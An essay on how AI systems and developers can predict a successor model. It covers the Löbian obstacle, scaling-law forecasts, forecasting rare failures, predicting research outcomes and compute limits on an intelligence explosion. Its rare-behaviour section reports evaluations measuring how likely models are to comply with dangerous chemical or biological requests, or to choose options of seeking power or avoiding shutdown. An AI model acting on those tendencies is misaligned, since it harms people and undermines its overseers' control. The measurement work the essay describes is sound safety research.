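An AI system that designs its own successor faces the same problem as human developers. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it can't check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. It has to reason about the successor abstractly, which they call Vingean reflection. The Alignment Forum's *Vingean reflection* describes how Deep Blue's programmers did something similar. They knew how the program searched through possible continuations, which justified their belief that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively about how to do so.

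MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, says that the standard model of rational choice, in which an agent compares the expected results of its options, doesn't capture this kind of reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares instead study agents that rely on formal proofs. They think real systems are unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs, but consider such agents the best model available.

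The difficulty they describe appears in a simple case. Let T be a formal theory that can describe the successor and its actions. The successor takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. Its designer, which also reasons in T, wants to prove that everything the successor does will be safe:

1. If the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe. The designer can confirm this from the successor's code.
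2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes is safe.

The designer never has to name an action, so the argument would work for a successor much smarter than the designer. But the designer can't prove step 2. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S. If the designer could prove step 2 for all actions, T would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. The designer could prove step 2 for a particular action only if it could prove directly that the action is safe, so it would have to check actions one by one. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle.

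A designer can approve a successor that reasons in a theory T by using a stronger theory, made up of T and the assumption that whatever T proves is true. But the successor, which has only T, can approve only successors that use a still weaker theory. Each generation can prove less than the one before, although each is supposed to be more capable.

Soares and Fallenstein report partial solutions in simplified models, and find that much of the difficulty remains in early attempts that use probabilities instead of proofs. The self-trust theorems for logical inductors are some progress, but they cover only an algorithm's trust in its own later beliefs. Abram Demski is now working on the case of two different reasoners. According to his mentor profile at MATS, a research training programme, one logical inductor represents human scientific progress and another represents AI progress, and the question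 is when the first should trust the second.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a system makes to itself should carry a proof. Checking a proof takes much less skill than finding one, so a simple checker could approve changes by a far more capable system. For example, a proof might establish that the new version never writes outside one folder because a guard in the code blocks all other writes. The proof wouldn't need to predict what the new version will write. A property like "does no harm" is much harder to express in a form that a checker could use.

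### Which questions about a successor survive

The argument from equal capability rules out reliable prediction only for exact outputs that are hard to find. A weaker system can't expect to predict a successor's new proof or long plan, but it may well predict the successor's answer to an easy question, unless the successor reads the prediction and contradicts it.

A weaker system could predict a stronger one's average performance without being as capable. Knowing that a successor will solve 80 percent of a set of problems doesn't help anyone solve a single one. The same is true of scores and comparisons, since ratings can rank two chess engines that both play far better than the person who calculates the ratings. But this doesn't show how to make such predictions for a system that hasn't been built. Chess ratings come from many recorded games, whereas developers of an unbuilt successor need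 forecasts based on measurements of smaller or earlier systems.

The argument doesn't rule out estimating the chance of a rare output either, but a known goal and a good track record help much less. An engine's record of winning 99 games in 100 doesn't show whether the chance of some unusual failure is one in a million or one in a billion. If the failure involves a strategy that nobody has thought of, a predictor may have to discover the strategy before it can estimate the chance. In that case, a weaker predictor has the same disadvantage as with exact outputs.

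## Forecasting a larger model from smaller ones

Before a large training run, developers usually train several smaller versions of the model, measure how performance changes with compute, and extend the trend to the size they plan to build. This forecast doesn't require the larger model's outputs or weights, which don't exist yet.

### Extrapolating the loss

The easiest quantity to extrapolate is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and developers average it over a large body of text. An average loss of 2.84 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 6 percent.

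If developers train models of different sizes with the same recipe, the loss usually falls along a power law:

L(C) = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. L₀ is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because text is never fully predictable. The constants A and α come from fitting the curve to the small models, and α determines how quickly the loss approaches L₀.

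Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters. They took the floor to be 1.9 and found α = 0.093, so ten times as much compute multiplies the part of the loss above 1.9 by 10^(−0.093), or about 0.807. Suppose developers have a recipe that follows this curve and train three small models:

| Training operations | Loss | Loss above 1.9 |
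|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.64 | 2.74 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.12 | 2.22 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.69 | 1.79 |

For a model trained with 10²¹ operations, the forecast loss would be 1.9 + 1.79 × 0.807³ = 2.84. The three small runs together use about 0.1 percent of the large run's compute.

The small runs don't determine the floor very precisely. A curve with a floor of 1.7 or 2.1 can pass through the first and last points and miss the middle one by only about 0.005. The forecast then becomes 2.80 or 2.88. Even a difference of 0.04 matters at that scale, because lowering the loss by that much takes about 1.6 times as much compute. At 10²⁴ operations the two forecasts are 0.18 apart.

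A fitted curve also applies only to the training recipe it was fitted to. Gundlach and colleagues note that other researchers found exponents from 0.092 to 0.154, and that the highest came from using a different tokenizer and data.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-4 in 2023. As the technical report describes, the company closely predicted the model's final loss using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success rate on some programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth.

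More recent work replaces the formula with a model trained on many earlier runs. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares such a model, with 2 billion parameters, to a power law fitted to each run. The learned model had lower average errors on all three collections of runs from pretraining (the main stage of training, on large amounts of text): 0.123, 0.247 and 0.275, against 0.349, 0.258 and 0.407 for the power law. But on reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, the learned model did worse than assuming that the last measured value would persist, and the best method tested did only slightly better than that assumption.

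### From loss to task scores

Developers mostly want to know which tasks a successor will be able to do, but a task score can change suddenly even when the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right half the time solves about one problem in 1,000, so it would probably score zero on a test of 200 problems. At 80 percent per step it solves 11 percent, and at 95 percent it solves 60 percent.

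To forecast a model's score on a multiple-choice test, developers also have to predict how it will spread its probability over the wrong answers, a complication that Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues described in 2024. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30 percent gets the question right if every wrong answer has less than 30 percent, but gets it wrong if one of them has 40 percent. Developers can infer little from the loss about how probability will be spread over the wrong answers.

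Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often a simple trend exists at all. They re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study, looking for scores that follow

y = a × exp(c × x) + b,

where y is the score, x measures how well the model predicts a chosen set of texts, and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or had no trend. The 39 percent is the share of tasks with a usable trend, so it is not a success rate for forecasts.

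Small changes in method can make a trend appear or disappear. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second study and found clearly different trends for three. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which offered more answer choices. Changing the texts used to measure the loss could change which of two training datasets looked better.

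Some of this irregularity may be avoidable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture and tokenizer. That helps a developer who wants to test a new architecture, but not one who plans to train the successor on new data.

Learned predictors also help forecast task scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for fitted S-shaped curves. The predictor needs earlier scores from the same run, so developers can use it only after they start training the large model.

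Forecasting is harder when all the small models score zero on a test, because there is no trend to extend. This may well be the case for the abilities that most worry developers in a successor model. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes giving the models hints, so that even small ones get some answers right. Researchers then fit one curve to both compute and the amount of help, and use it to forecast the score of a large model with no hints. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), most other methods need either a family of models of different sizes or scores well above zero, and nobody had tested earlier scaling-law methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

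### Rare behaviour at deployment scale

Another kind of extrapolation keeps the model the same and increases the number of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a failure that never appears in a test of 1,000 queries will appear among 100,000.

The method relies on a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular bad output. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying. For a specific output, researchers can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens, without waiting for the output to occur.

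Jones and colleagues found that if p is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries, then −log p shrinks roughly as a power of n. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁷. Ten times as many queries multiplied the exponent by 0.7. Applying that factor twice more gives an exponent of −4.9 for 10,000 queries and −3.43 for 100,000, so the forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 is 10^(−3.43), or about one in 2,700. In practice, they fit the curve to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect such a curve for many distributions.

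They tested the method on several Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The baseline fitted a bell curve to a transformed version of all the elicitation probabilities, not just the highest. The table gives the average errors as factors, so 50 means a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low. The last two rows are for tests of 1,000 queries.

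| Forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 20 | 320 |

Forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. The method's estimates were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. An underestimate can lead developers to release an unsafe model.

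In a second set of tests, a model answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts. Each question had a bad option, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

An error factor of 20 or 50 would be useless for most purposes, but plain sampling provides even less information about failures this rare. However, the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and Jones and colleagues note that deployed models process billions a day. The forecasts rely on the assumption that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. A failure with an unusual trigger could depart from the fitted curve if no test query came close to triggering it. The method also needs some runs of the finished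 model, as a surrogate of the successor does.

### Predicting which idea will work

Developers building a successor also have to decide which changes to make. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) points out that many proposed ideas don't improve results, so researchers use a lot of computing on experiments they later discard. If a language model could predict which ideas would fail, researchers could skip those experiments.

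*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict, from descriptions of two competing research ideas, which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The 1,585 test pairs came from conference papers, and at least one idea in each pair was published after the model's training data ended. Even with a tool that searched earlier papers, GPT-4.1 was right 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing, and other leading models of the time did about as well. After training on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 with the search tool reached 77 percent. At that accuracy, testing only the predicted winner of each pair would halve the number of experiments and keep the better idea about three times in four.

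Wen and colleagues checked whether the model relied on superficial clues, such as which idea was newer or more complicated. They tested 289 possible clues, and on pairs where a clue pointed to the wrong idea, the model's accuracy still averaged 68.5 percent.

The comparison with people was much smaller, with 45 pairs about language processing. The trained system was right on 29 of them, and the majority vote of five experts on 22. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which the model could not have seen, it was right on 21. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8 percent of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to models with 8 billion parameters, using results from public leaderboards.

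Newer studies predict the size of an improvement as well as its direction. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, totaling about 172,000 H100 GPU-hours. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each proposed change would help, and measured the rank correlation between its predictions and the real results. Across five settings, the correlation averaged 0.51 without past results and 0.77 when the prompt included earlier experiments from the same setting. In a separate test on five pretraining settings, including experiments from the other four settings raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

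Past results mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, the weakest of 13 language models given past results ranked the changes better than the strongest did without them. More reasoning raised Opus 5's correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while past results raised it to 0.89 even at the low reasoning setting.

A simple statistical method that looked up similar past experiments transferred badly between settings. In one case, it predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would help because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the new setting already used Muon, and the change made results worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly, without seeing any past results.

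Wang and colleagues also tested whether the predictions lead to better choices. They repeatedly drew 16 candidate changes and let each method choose three to run. In the most thoroughly tested setting, three random choices fell short of the best candidate by 0.0132 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. The choices Opus 5 made when given past results fell short by 0.0007. Running three experiments instead of 16 takes about a fifth of the computing, not counting the experiments that produced the past results.

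The predictor can be a small model. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that a small model trained on the outcomes of machine learning programs used 13 to 1,061 times less processor time than the large prompted models it was compared with. The small model was weakest at predicting which programs would run out of time.

Some results can't be predicted exactly because repeating an experiment gives a slightly different score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this variation by running 24 experiments nine times each. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the task, the plan and the results so far, and divided each error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Always guessing the previous score gives an error of 0.608, while random variation alone accounts for at least 0.211. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors,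 and would close 90 percent of it by October 2030 if the trend continued.

Nearly all these experiments were small. The pretraining models in Wang and colleagues' study had between 100 and 190 million parameters, and each of Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments ran on a single H100. The predictors learned from small experiments to forecast other small experiments, so the results don't show whether they could predict which changes would still help in a much larger model.

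### Whether compute limits self-improvement

AI systems that do research can propose changes faster than anyone can test them. If every promising change needs a run at nearly full size, the available computing power limits how fast AI can improve itself, however many AI researchers there are. If developers can forecast the results from smaller runs, they can evaluate more changes with the same computers.

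The dispute is mainly about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms at an accelerating rate without new chips. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, among others, has argued that this possibility should be taken seriously. Some models of it omit the limit on experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, leaves that limit for future research.

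*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats research as having two inputs, computing and thinking. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing, for instance through better-designed experiments. If σ is below 1, extra thinking eventually adds almost nothing unless computing grows too.

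They estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers and computing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers depending on how they measured research computing. σ was 2.58 when they used the total amount, and −0.10, effectively zero, when they used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that it could run. Computing had become cheaper, but each full-size experiment had become more expensive because the models had grown.

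The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much computing on research as on training. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because it makes the number of full-size experiments constant.

Forecasting enters the second version through a factor x:

number of experiments = x × (research computing / training computing)

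If a company spends a third as much on research as on training, the number of experiments it can afford depends on how small an informative experiment can be. If only full-size runs are informative (x = 1), it can afford a third of an experiment for each model it trains. If experiments a thousandth of the size give accurate forecasts (x = 1,000), it can afford about 333.

A large x makes research faster, but Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed x does not change the conditions for an explosion. To sustain one when σ is below 1, x has to keep growing as the algorithms improve. Their equations show how fast. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, and suppose x grows in proportion to A^η. With plenty of AI researchers, the rate at which A improves is then proportional to

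A^(φ + ηλ),

and growth is explosive if φ + ηλ is greater than 1. Here φ describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress, and λ, which is at most 1, describes how much extra research effort helps. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, for example, η would have to exceed 0.625. Every time the algorithms became twice as good, developers would have to get equally accurate forecasts from experiments about a third smaller relative to the largest models. With a fixed x, φ itself would have to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

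### Gains that appear only at scale

Small experiments can't replace large ones if the most important improvements barely show up at small scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by removing improvements from a small model one by one, but could account for less than a factor of 10.

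They attribute most of the difference to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The larger was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, which cut the computing needed by a factor of 352 when extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets. The other, a new way of dividing computing between model size and the amount of training data, cut it by a factor of 3.7. With smaller improvements included, the total reduction is a factor of about 3,360 at that scale, but only about 20 for models trained with 10¹⁶ operations.

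Developers needed the new way of dividing computing between model size and data because an earlier forecast was wrong. In 2020, researchers fitted scaling laws to small models and concluded that developers should put most extra computing into larger models. In 2022, others found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that attributes the mistake partly to the small size of the original models.

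The transformer supports a more optimistic conclusion. In Gundlach and colleagues' small runs, its advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they set a harder target. A researcher could have seen this growing gap by fitting a curve to each type of model, but not by comparing one model of each. Gundlach and colleagues also rely on extrapolation, since no one trained an LSTM with a 2023 budget, and their exact figures depend heavily on the LSTM's fitted exponent. The 2024 study, which fitted data from earlier models, found that changes in the exponents contributed very little.

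Detecting a small improvement from small experiments requires accurate curves. Suppose two designs perform equally well in small experiments, but the exponent of one is larger by a fraction δ. After d tenfold increases in computing, the better design needs 10^(δd) times less computing for the same loss. To detect a 20 percent saving in computing from experiments a thousandth of the size, developers have to measure the difference between the exponents to within about 3 percent of the exponents' value. With experiments a millionth of the size, they have to measure it to within about 1.6 percent. A major change like the transformer is much easier to detect, unless it makes small models worse. Gundlach and colleagues consider this possible, and in that case researchers might abandon the change before they had a curve to extend.

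If most future gains are small or the same at every scale, accurate curves and good predictions of which ideas will work could replace many large runs. If the gains depend on rare new designs that help only in large models, developers will need large runs to find some of those designs, and x can't keep growing.

### Evidence from 2026

Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much more a person or model can achieve with a fixed amount of computing by using better judgement. In their benchmark, a model chooses experiments and interprets the results while a separate AI system writes the code. Each attempt has 40 hours on one graphics processor. They compared each model with the best attempt by any of 24 human experts at the same task. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing than the experts to reach the same result, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This advantage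 had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

They then put this growth rate into a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The share of simulations in which better research judgement alone led to runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as fast in frontier research as it does on small tasks with quick, reliable scores. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the advantage of the two models they tested fell by about half, but with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

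The models also progressed mainly by tuning and combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions and found none with a truly new component. If the next large gain needs a new architecture, as Gundlach and colleagues' history suggests it might, this trend is little help in predicting how soon AI systems will find one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes computing for experiments and for training among the possible bottlenecks. Jaffe and Sherburn added their measurements to its model and found that AI could sustain accelerating progress under most plausible assumptions if it ran all of a lab's research. If a third of the research budget still went to people, that finding would no longer hold once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

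Researchers still disagree widely about the outcome. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil said they disagreed most about the chance of a software-only explosion on a fixed pool of computing. He put it at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence.

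AI companies may already have better evidence, since they know how often their small experiments correctly predicted the results of their largest runs, but they rarely publish it. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss the case for making such data public.
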